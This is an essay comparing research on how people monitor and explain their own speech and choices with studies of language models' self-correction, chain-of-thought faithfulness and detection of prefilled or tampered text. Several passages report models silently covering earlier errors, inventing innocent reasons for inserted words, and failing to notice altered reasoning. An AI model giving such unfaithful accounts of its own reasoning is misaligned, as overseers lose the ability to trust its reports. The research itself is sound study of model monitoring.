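Entropy is the average surprise at the drawn token. For a 50/50 split, it is about 0.69 nats. In the 98/2 case, the surprise is only 0.02 nats for the likely token and about 3.9 for the unlikely one, but the unlikely one comes up just once in 50 draws on average.

The 50/50 split loosely resembles a speaker undecided between "cat" and "dog". Nozari's measure depends on the top two candidates, whereas entropy depends on the whole list. In a 40/40/20 split, the top two are also tied, but the entropy is higher, at about 1.05 nats. High entropy is often harmless, because many words could sensibly follow a phrase like "The study found that". A model that has thoroughly learned a false fact may state it with very low entropy.

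A more important difference is that conflict triggers a response in Nozari's theory, while ordinary sampling software draws a token however high the entropy is. The network may well suppress a bad candidate within a single pass, much as a speaker suppresses an obscene slip. But once the software has added a wrong token to the text, only a later pass can correct it, so the model is more like a speaker who has said the wrong word than one who stops at "v-".

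### Corrections that leave no trace

Models sometimes write a mistake and later continue as if they had written the right thing. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study that found illogical jumps in Putnam solutions, calls these *restoration errors*. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out when Bernadette should leave for a premiere to arrive 5 minutes before Wayne. Her drive takes 16 minutes and his takes 4. The model first wrote that she must leave 9 minutes before he arrives. Its next step added up to 9 minutes again but concluded that she must leave 21 minutes before he arrives, which is correct. From there it reached the right answer, that she should leave 17 minutes before he does, without ever acknowledging that its earlier figure was wrong.

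Arcuschin and colleagues searched for such cases in the answers that five models without reasoning training gave to three sets of maths and science problems. Another language model judged the steps. Such cases made up at most 0.12 per cent of correct answers to primary-school word problems and between 0.2 and 2.1 per cent of correct answers to the harder sets. Some of them may not be real errors. For example, the judge flagged one model for writing that a person must stand "at least 1 foot" beyond a dragon's flames to be safe.

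The researchers now report this part of their work as a negative result. The problems were old enough to have been in the models' training data, so a model may have memorized the answer and reached 17 minutes without detecting anything wrong with the 9. The examples are therefore poor evidence that models monitor their own text.

### A model's own errors and other people's

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models can catch an error but fail to do so in their own text. It presents each error in two ways, either in the model's reply or in the user's message. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the false answer is "3". The model ended its turn without comment when the 3 was at the start of its own reply, but objected and answered 2 when the 3 was in the user's message.

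Tsui measured the difference by how often a model reached the right final answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A model that recovered from 80 per cent of users' errors but only 40 per cent of its own would have a blind spot of 50 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In reasoning models it was small or negative, meaning that some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own text than from users' errors.

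The ordinary models could evidently correct many of these errors, since adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Tsui argues that the blind spot comes from training. Developers train ordinary chat models mostly on polished answers, and a typical one contains no "wait", "hold on" or similar phrase. In text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such phrases in one collection and 170 in another. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of this kind, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. Tsui scored the models' answers, so these gains reflect corrected errors and not just more uses of "wait".

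In this design, an error in the user's message also comes before a new turn, so Tsui can't fully separate the effect of who seems to have made the error from the effect of starting a new turn. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating them. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a calculator's output or a block labelled as memory. They counted how often the model explicitly rejected the claim.

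An outside label raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. For example, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected the claim in none of 30 arithmetic problems without the label, but in 26 when the claim appeared as memory. Repetition alone doesn't explain the effect, because placing a second copy of the claim inside one model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points.

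Explicit correction is a strict standard, because models often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the false claim. Labelling the claim as coming from an outside source made no statistically reliable difference to their final answers, but with 30 problems in each test, Chen and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from its own reasoning about 83 per cent of the time, but the same kind of claim from an outside source at most 3.3 per cent of the time. Even with an outside label, it adopted the claim 70 per cent of the time when instructed to treat the memory as true.

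Researchers had written these errors into the models' text, and a model may process such text differently from its own. Tsui therefore also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and put them in a user's message. The models then caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them, so they had the knowledge to catch those the first time. The rest may be beyond their ability, so the blind spot of 64.5 per cent does not estimate how often models miss correctable errors in ordinary use.

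Errors are harder to deal with when a model acts as an agent, using software to carry out a task. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 mistakes that agents had made during such tasks, then had 12 models continue from just after each mistake. Many of the mistakes produced no warning. For instance, if an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the software reports success. Without help, the best model fully recovered in only 16 per cent of its attempts. Some failures were unavoidable because 15 of the mistakes were impossible to undo. The researchers couldn't establish whether another 57 could be undone.

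Models also had trouble correcting errors that were pointed out to them. In one set of tasks, telling the models that they had made an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference. Guidance on how to repair it raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228 attempts at errors with a known fix. Most attempts started from another model's error, so the result only partly tests how models handle their own mistakes.

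Studies differ on whether people catch more errors in their own speech or in someone else's. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite experiments in which participants detected more errors in other people's speech, but they write that researchers frequently find the opposite when speakers can hear themselves normally. Either result would make sense. Speakers have to plan their next words while they check the last ones, and such competing demands can reduce error detection. But speakers have access to their plan as well as the sound, while listeners have only the sound.

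Neither explanation easily accounts for the gap in models. The same network processes the user's text and the model's own, and in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the false claim was identical in both. Changing its label was enough to make models reject it far more often.

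## Can speakers and models tell when their own words have been replaced?

People rarely doubt which words are their own, even though speech carries no label showing who produced it. Researchers have tested the basis for this certainty by secretly replacing people's words while they speak and models' words while they write.

### Does speech start from a definite message?

In Levelt's model of speaking, the message comes before the words, so speakers can check what they say against what they meant. Levelt wrote in 1989 that "the mother of each speech act is a communicative intention", but he set aside the question of where intentions come from.

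Daniel Dennett objected in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that this puts most of the work of composing a sentence into a stage that the model doesn't explain. He proposed that many specialised processes suggest words and phrases at once and compete for control of speech over milliseconds. The speaker's general frame of mind favours some suggestions over others, but no single process holds the finished message. On this account, people would often find out exactly what they are saying by saying it.

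Suppose a woman leaves a cinema mildly disappointed. A friend asks about the film, and she says "It was a bit long". On Levelt's account, she had judged the film too long before she spoke. On Dennett's, she may have come close to saying "slow" or "predictable" instead, and she learns what her complaint is when she hears herself say "long".

The two views make different predictions about someone who says one word and hears another. If speakers compare what they hear against a definite intention, they should notice the wrong word. If they work out what they said from all the evidence, including the sound of their own voice, they may accept it. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) call these the *comparator* and *inferential* accounts in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, and favour the second.

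### Saying "grey" and hearing "green"

The same group, based at Lund University in Sweden, built equipment to test this. In Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, 78 Swedish speakers did a Stroop task, in which they saw colour words and named the colour of the letters, ignoring what the words said. They heard their own voices slightly louder than normal through a sound-isolating headset, while an experimenter in a hidden room recorded them saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green).

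On four of the 250 trials, the software blocked the word the participant was saying and played a recording of them saying the other word. A participant who saw the word "green" in grey letters would correctly say "grey" but hear their own voice say "green", which is an easy mistake to make in this task. The screen then displayed the question "What did you say?"

The exchange had to be almost simultaneous with the real word, or participants could notice the delay. In the 92 trials where the timing was within the range the researchers had set in advance, participants detected 32 per cent of the exchanges. The researchers counted even vague confusion as detection, and hardly anyone was certain. When the timing was outside that range, participants detected 56 per cent.

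Across all 155 trials, well timed or not, participants failed to detect 91 exchanges. In 35 of these, they answered the question with the word they had heard. In 15, they corrected themselves, for example by saying "I mean grey", although they had said "grey" the first time. In another 27, they reported the word they had actually said, but explained in an interview afterwards that they had been correcting a mistake. The other 14 were unclear. In total, participants accepted the inserted word as their own in 77 of the 91 cases (85 per cent). When no word had been replaced, they repeated what they had said 99.4 per cent of the time, so inattention to the question can't explain the result.

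The 27 cases that depend on the interview are weaker evidence, because participants had to remember what they had been thinking several minutes earlier. Without these cases, the figure falls to 55 per cent. The self-corrections are more striking because participants were correcting errors they hadn't made, although self-correction would normally count as evidence that speakers monitor their speech well.

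### Attention, temptation and strange voices

In 2015, speech researchers at University College London disputed the Lund group's numbers and interpretation. They calculated that participants had detected about 73 per cent of the exchanges. Their figure included trials that the Lund group had left out because the participant had already caught an exchange. The Lund group replied that someone who has caught one exchange starts looking for more, so later trials no longer resemble ordinary speech.

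Leaving those trials out could bias the result in the other direction, because participants who never noticed an exchange contributed up to four trials, while those who noticed the first contributed only one. But participants detected 38 per cent of first exchanges, when nobody had been alerted, even though half of these exchanges were badly timed. That is close to the 41 per cent for all the trials the Lund group analysed, so the choice of trials probably didn't create the effect.

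The critics also argued that the Stroop task is unlike conversation because people have to hold back the written word while they name the colour, which may leave less attention for checking what they say. The Lund group replied that the task makes checking unusually easy, because there is a right answer on the screen and people almost always give it. Words also compete in all speech. A clear right answer should make an exchange easier to catch, but the inserted word was also the one participants had just been trying not to say. Lind and colleagues themselves expect that someone who named a picture of a cat and heard "mat" would not accept it.

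The critics' remaining objection was that a recording doesn't sound like one's own voice as one hears it while speaking, and that participants might have accepted a stranger's voice just as readily. The Lund group was content with this possibility, since the inferential account allows people to use any plausible evidence. Some later work supports it. In *Speaking with an alien voice*, Franken, Hartsuiker and colleagues (2020) had 36 people hold a vowel while hearing their voice raised by five semitones, so that it no longer sounded like them. When the researchers briefly shifted the pitch further, the speakers still adjusted their own pitch to compensate. They evidently treated the strange voice as feedback on their own speech, although these adjustments may be too automatic to show that the speakers felt the voice was theirs.

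The exchange experiment is weaker evidence about Dennett's main claim, that speakers settle their meaning while talking. Participants saw exactly which word to say and said it, so their intention was hardly vague. The result does challenge the idea that people know what they have just said mainly by consulting their intention. Many participants instead believed what they heard, much as people in the group's earlier research defended choices they had not made. Testing Dennett's main claim would require free conversation, where nobody can record the right word in advance.

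### Replacing a model's words as it writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent for language models, a test in which 19 open models answered 100 factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" before the model generated the next token. Every model became less certain about the tokens that followed a replacement. Depending on the model, 1 to 46 per cent of replies mentioned that a word was out of place. But fewer than one reply in a thousand mentioned that a word had been substituted.

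When a model did comment, it usually gave an innocent explanation. After the software inserted "rowboat" into one model's answer about the number of days in a week, the model apologised and wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" Another wrote that it had been trying to be playful, and a third attributed the inserted word to a typing error in the user's question. These accounts resemble those of the Swedish speakers who believed they had said "green" by mistake.

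The resemblance is limited. "Green" was a plausible mistake, whereas "rowboat" makes no sense in a sentence about the days of the week. The models also had no reason to attribute a stray word to interference, and a typing error was a sensible explanation. Their rising uncertainty doesn't show that they recognised the word as foreign, because nonsense makes any text harder to continue. The software replaced every "the", which made most replies repetitive or incoherent, so it is hard to tell how a model would react to a single replacement.

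Another difference is that a participant who heard "green" had still felt their mouth form "grey", whereas the model's text contains only the inserted word. Any trace of the word the model would have written survives only in the activations from before the swap. To judge whether a word was its own, a model could reread the text and estimate what it would probably have written, or it could use those earlier activations.

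### When a model claims a word it did not write

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in Anthropic's Claude models. The user showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then supplied the answer with a *prefill*, text that someone else places in a model's turn as if the model had written it. In one case the prefill was "bread", which was unrelated to the sentence. When the user then asked whether the model had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 normally replied that the word had been an accident.

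Lindsey repeated the exchange using *concept injection*, which adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model. He added the pattern for "bread" to the activations for the sentence before the prefill. The written conversation was unchanged, but the model now tended to claim the word was intentional. It also made up a reason for thinking of bread, though in this example it went on to find the reason odd and backed away from it.

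He tested this on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the model wasn't just confused by interference. Injecting the right concept after the prefill, while the user was asking about it, didn't work either. The model's answer therefore depended on what its activations had contained before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in several other Claude models.

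This is good evidence that the model used its earlier states and didn't simply reread the words, but weaker evidence that it consulted an intention. The injection may have changed how the model represented the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response when the model worked out its answer from scratch. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise the related concern that a model in this type of experiment may detect that something is unusual without representing its own state as such.

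The Lund group changed what speakers heard without changing what they intended to say, and many speakers accepted the replacement as their own. When Lindsey changed only Claude's word, Claude usually disowned it. When he also altered the earlier activations to match, Claude accepted the word more often. These results don't show that Claude judges its own words better than people do, because the "bread" given to Claude was a much less likely answer than the "green" played to speakers. "Bread" is closer to the case of the cat and the "mat", where people should also notice the replacement.

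### A topic chosen before the first word

If models can use their earlier states to judge a prefill, those states should contain information about what the model was going to write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for this information in open models. They gave Meta's Llama-3.1-70B open-ended requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and had it answer each one 50 times. The chat version kept returning to the same few topics, while the base version, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, covered a much wider range.

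Consistent answers alone don't prove that the model had picked a food before it started to write, since it could make the same choice each time it reached the relevant word. So G. and Lindsey also started the answer for it with a prefill such as "Haggis is" and measured the entropy of the rest, meaning how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were. In all eight subject areas they tried, entropy was higher when the prefill followed the open request than when it followed a request to describe the prefilled item. This suggests that the prefill had disrupted a choice the model had already made. The base version showed the opposite pattern.

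A language model's early choice of topic only loosely resembles the message in Levelt's model. The language model may select pizza as its topic before it has worked out any of what it will write about pizza, so most of the content could take shape during writing, as Dennett suggested for people.

G. and Lindsey also found a subtler sign that models treat their own text differently. Across several model families, entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had written itself than on other text. Some of that gap comes from comparing chat replies with different material, such as web pages. But when five chat models read one another's answers to the same 20 questions, each still had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models and grew with model size. In one model with released versions from several stages of training, it appeared only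 after the model was trained as an assistant.

Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens that it had considered likely, so reading the text back brings few surprises. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and measured how the model's entropy changed:

Δ*H* / *H* ≈ *a* (*S* − *H*) / *H* + *β*

Here *H* is the entropy before the new token, *S* is how surprising the token was, and Δ*H* is the change in entropy afterwards. Entropy is the average surprise the model should expect, so *S* − *H* is how far the token's surprise exceeded that average. A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what comes next, and *a* measures the strength of this effect. The constant *β* is the change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. It was close to zero in ordinary text but strongly negative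 in the chat format, where the model grew more confident even after such tokens.

G. and Lindsey then adjusted the model's internal representation of surprise directly, and its entropy rose or fell accordingly. A model can recognise its own text in this way without remembering having written it. It may find the text familiar, as someone might recognise an old letter as their own from its turns of phrase.

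### Working out the answer when asked

The researchers also asked Llama directly whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They warned it that there was a 50 per cent chance of this, and told it to give a verdict after answering. To find out what the verdict depended on, they replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those from a different question. They could do this after the model had finished its answer, so the text stayed the same.

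If the model had freely chosen to write about pizza, swapping in activations from a question about haggis could make it conclude that the start of its answer was a prefill. The researchers produced such false alarms in all eight subject areas, although in some only with the right timing. Swapping activations could also make the model miss a real prefill. In five areas where the model had correctly detected a prefill, it had given "prefilled" a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99. After the researchers swapped in activations from a question that matched the prefill, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

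G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between a stored intention and the finished answer. The swap allows a simpler explanation, because activations from a question about haggis also carry the information that the user asked about haggis. An answer about pizza would then look wrong even to a reader who had not planned to write about something else. In either case, the model seems to reach its verdict only when it has to give one. It uses earlier states as evidence for an inference, so access to those states and inference are not really alternatives.

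The verdict also did not depend on surprise. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap that lay along the model's representations of surprise and entropy, the verdict did not change, while the rest of the swap reproduced the full effect. At least in this model, familiarity with its own text and its answer about who wrote it therefore rely on different mechanisms.

The reasons a model gives may not match either mechanism. In one transcript, Llama correctly reported a prefill about the colour blue and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone. Its instructions had told it to look for changes in style. The swaps, which used other questions, suggest the topic may have mattered more.

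### Resisting a prefill without recognising it

A model can also return to its own view without identifying the inserted text as someone else's. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. Then they inserted text arguing for the other option, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference (*resistance*) and whether it answered "not me" when asked who had written the text (*detection*).

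Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text as inserted. Wang and colleagues report this as a *balanced accuracy* of 55 to 68 per cent, the average of the success rates on inserted and genuine text. For example, detecting 35 per cent of insertions with no false positives gives (35 + 100) / 2 = 67.5 per cent, while guessing would give 50. With the most helpful prompts the researchers tried, Claude detected 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how the researchers asked.

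In 32 to 40 per cent of trials, Claude either detected the inserted text or resisted it, but not both. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, Claude returned to its usual preference without recognising the text as foreign in 28 per cent of trials, and recognised it but went along with it in 4 per cent. When the insertion was the start of Claude's answer, these figures were 12 and 28 per cent respectively.

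The Swedish speakers who said "I mean grey" also returned to the right answer while believing they had said the wrong word themselves. People and models can evidently correct a statement by checking it against what they know or prefer, without knowing where it came from. In the models, detecting inserted reasoning and resisting it seemed to depend on different cues. Having another model reword the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's preference.

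Other cues could mislead the models. In longer records of programming work, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim the work as their own when it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that had accidentally got into another model's messages. Someone who remembered writing a text wouldn't need either clue, so in these cases the models were probably inferring the author.

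Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether models are better at detecting changes to their own text. They altered the written reasoning of four open reasoning models and asked each model whether anyone had changed it. Even when asked, the models usually did only slightly better than chance, and they often failed to notice that the last half of their reasoning was missing. They did no better on their own reasoning than on another model's. They were good at finding an inserted step only when it was unrelated to the problem, a change any careful reader could notice.

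This seems to conflict with the lower entropy that G. and Lindsey found when models read their own answers. But their swaps suggest that a model can respond differently to its own text without using that difference when it says who wrote it. The two studies used different models, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

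## How accurately can people say why they did something?

People can recognise a sentence as their own and still be wrong about why they said it. Usually nobody can check the reasons people give for their words and actions, because nobody else knows the real cause either. Researchers can check them when brain damage keeps a patient from knowing the real cause, or when an experimenter has secretly arranged it.

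### False accounts after brain damage

Doctors originally used the word *confabulation* for false memories that some patients describe after brain damage. A man with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1, may tell a visitor that he spent the morning at work when he has been in hospital for weeks. He believes it, so he isn't lying. Memory loss alone doesn't explain such stories, since many people with severe amnesia say that they can't remember.

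Patients can also confabulate about their reasons. The best-known example comes from neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's studies of people with a *split brain*. Surgeons had cut their corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field. In most people, the left hemisphere also controls speech.

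In one trial, a patient saw a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, so only the claw reached the hemisphere that could speak. He had to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel, which goes with snow. The experimenter asked him why. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, he replied "Oh, that's simple" and said that the claw went with the chicken and that the shovel was for cleaning out the chickens' shed.

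The patient was right about the chicken, but he made up the explanation for the shovel when he could have said that he didn't know. *Creative brains* describes how Gazzaniga concluded from such answers that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which connects incomplete information into a story that makes sense. Patients don't always have such a neat story. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, describes a patient called Joe who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

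The separation between the hemispheres is less complete than these cases suggest. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) cites growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in the visual field, and can report them in speech or with either hand. This challenges the idea that each hemisphere has a separate mind. It matters less for the shovel case, because the patient would not have needed to invent an explanation about a dirty shed if the speaking hemisphere had identified the snow. But the case can't show how often people with intact brains invent explanations for what they do.

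### Identical stockings and a cold teacher

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that healthy people often explain themselves in much the same way. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When the researchers later asked them to name a detergent, students who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the average frequency of the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

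Some of these reasons may have been true. If the pairs raised the rate from 10 to 20 per cent, about half the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, and the researchers couldn't tell which half. When asked directly, about a third of students said the pairs had probably affected them. But these reports matched the real effects poorly. For some words, nobody reported an influence. For another, 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as the pair had probably influenced.

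In a better-known study, researchers posed as consumer surveyors in a shop and asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

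Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have directly caused people's choices. People may have examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it was as good as the last. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would have led them to the pair on the far right. Position would then have mattered only by setting the order of inspection, and people would have been right to deny that they chose by position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects more broadly that the study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding.

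Neither objection explains why people said that their chosen pair was better made. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks' article suggests that the experiment strongly encouraged confabulation. Since there was no good reason to prefer any pair, any reason people gave had to be wrong. The commentary compares the experiment to testing colour vision in dim light and concluding that people are bad at seeing colours. People might report their reasons accurately when they have some.

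This is a strong objection to the stocking study, but it applies less well to another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Participants watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most people who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group found these traits irritating because they disliked him, but they denied this and insisted that the traits had made them like him less.

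Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and people might have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that the results would not hold up under a proper analysis of *demand characteristics*, the cues that lead participants to give the answer they think a researcher wants. They also called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective.

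Nisbett and Wilson explained the errors by proposing that people asked for a reason judge what would be a plausible cause, rather than looking back at the process that led to their behaviour. Someone who says "I liked the people" when asked why they enjoyed a party may only have considered why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that their worst enemies weren't there. Such judgements are often right, but they rely mostly on knowledge a stranger would also have.

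### Explaining the choice of the wrong face

The stocking and detergent studies compare groups, so they can't prove that a particular person's explanation was false. The Lund group, which later swapped speakers' words as they spoke, used a card trick to show that an individual's explanation was false. In Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. Three times in each session, he used a hidden second card to hand them the photograph they had rejected instead.

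Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. When everything they said in interviews afterwards is counted, they detected at most 26 per cent. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Participants with unlimited time to choose detected more swaps than those with two or five seconds, but still missed most of them. Detection did not depend on whether the two faces looked alike. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), by the same group, reports a second experiment with 80 people, in which detection was similar, at 27.5 per cent.

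Some of the explanations were certainly false. One participant had chosen a blonde woman but, when holding the other photograph, said the reason for the choice was her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Many reasons were too general to classify. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real choices and swapped ones.

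This similarity shows only that a listener can't tell true explanations from false ones by tone or detail. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, that people may be confabulating even when nobody has swapped anything. The similarity doesn't establish that, because a true and a false explanation can sound equally confident.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the later interviews ruled out politeness as the main reason participants didn't mention the swaps, though it might explain some of their silence. In a Lund University thesis, Vogel found that people missed some false feedback even when they had been told to look for it. Participants may also have changed their minds on seeing the new photograph and truthfully described what they now liked. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) found that when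 people saw the same pair again, they became more likely to choose the face they had first rejected. Dark hair might therefore be an honest reason for a new preference, but it can't explain why someone chose a blonde woman a few seconds earlier.

### Asking how instead of why

Careful questioning makes people much more likely to notice a swap. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with 30 students. After two of the three swaps, the experimenter asked each student the usual question, why they had chosen that face. After the other swap, the experimenter placed the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before they could turn it over.

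The interviewer asked participants to go back to the moment when they first saw the pair of faces and describe what they looked at, in what order, and what happened just before they decided. The interviewer never asked "why", and if participants drifted into general remarks about their taste, the interviewer brought them back to that moment. One participant described holding the first face in mind and laying it over the second "like a tracing".

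With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with 33 per cent after the usual question. They detected 32 per cent of the swaps immediately, compared with 10 per cent. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people usually don't know how they reached a decision but can learn to find out.

The increase in detection is large, but it is weaker evidence that people can report their reasons accurately. Participants could notice a swap just by remembering which face they had chosen, and nobody could check whether the process they described had taken place. The two conditions also differed in more than the questions. Participants who got the usual question explained their choice while looking at the wrong face, which could supply them with false reasons, whereas the interviewed participants gave their account before they saw it. The interviewer also knew which photographs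 had been swapped, though the researchers replied that an interviewer who avoided describing the faces could not have given the answer away.

### Choosing homes and films

A better test would use decisions for which people do have reasons, and would measure those reasons without asking people what they are. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) designed such a task in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, and Morris and other researchers have since adapted it for language models. In two of the 2025 studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, participants chose between real films and at the end had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

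The standard model of such choices gives each option a value:

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Here *x*₁ is the home's score on the first attribute, from 0 to 1, and *w*₁ is how much the person cares about that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores the rest. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.695. One that scores 0.4 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.50, so this person should choose the larger home. Morris and colleagues worked backwards from each participant's 100 choices to find the weights that best accounted for them. After choosing, participants reported how much they thought they had cared about each attribute.

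Many people don't weigh everything like this. They may go by a single attribute, give equal weight to everything they care about, or note which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models of these shortcuts too, and found that only 40 per cent of participants used the full method. Research in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used it, so it probably underestimated how well people knew their own reasons.

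For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated. The average was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. Around half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, so they could get a perfect score just by naming it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

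People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also described the home task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The scientists correctly predicted how accurate people would be about their methods, but expected an average correlation of only 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, which three of them made.

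### What an observer could have guessed

High accuracy doesn't prove introspection. Suppose a woman choosing between homes says that size mattered most to her, and the weights fitted to her choices agree. She may have been aware of comparing sizes as she chose. But she may also have noticed afterwards that she kept picking the larger home, or assumed that size matters to everyone. An observer who sees all her choices can make the same inferences without access to her thoughts. If she is more accurate than the observer, she must have had information that the observer lacked.

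Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this kind of test in 1977 and described an early version by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long job application and judged the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women then reported how each detail had affected their judgements. Observers who hadn't read the application guessed the effects from brief descriptions of the details.

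Participants were very accurate about what had affected their judgement of intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 between reported and real effects. The observers' correlation was 0.98. For the other three judgements, the participants' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did about as badly. The two groups gave very similar answers, whether or not those answers were accurate.

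Adair and Spinner objected to using this similarity as evidence against introspection. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways, so an observer's correct guess doesn't prove that the participant was guessing too. Shared errors are stronger evidence, because people who observed their own reasons should not make the same mistakes as strangers. But Nisbett and Bellows compared group averages. If one woman knew that spilled coffee had put her off, but most others didn't mind it, the average might not show that her report was accurate.

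Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each of 421 observers with one person from the first home study or the film study. The observers and the 723 people who had made choices totaled 1,144 participants. Each observer saw all of their partner's choices and tried to work out the weights and method behind them. The observers earned more money for accurate answers, while the people who had made the choices did not.

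The choosers were still more accurate than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, so the observers must have averaged about 0.63 and 0.32. Inference therefore explains much of the choosers' accuracy but not all of it. The choosers were also better at reporting their method, though by a smaller margin.

Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely source of the participants' extra information, but say they haven't ruled out other explanations. One is that people know facts about themselves that an observer doesn't, such as that they once hated living in a small flat. If this were the explanation, observers of similar age and background to their partner should have done better, and so should participants with more experience of choosing homes or films, but neither group did. The researchers asked people about their choices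 only afterwards, so the results can't show what people would have reported if they had thought aloud while choosing.

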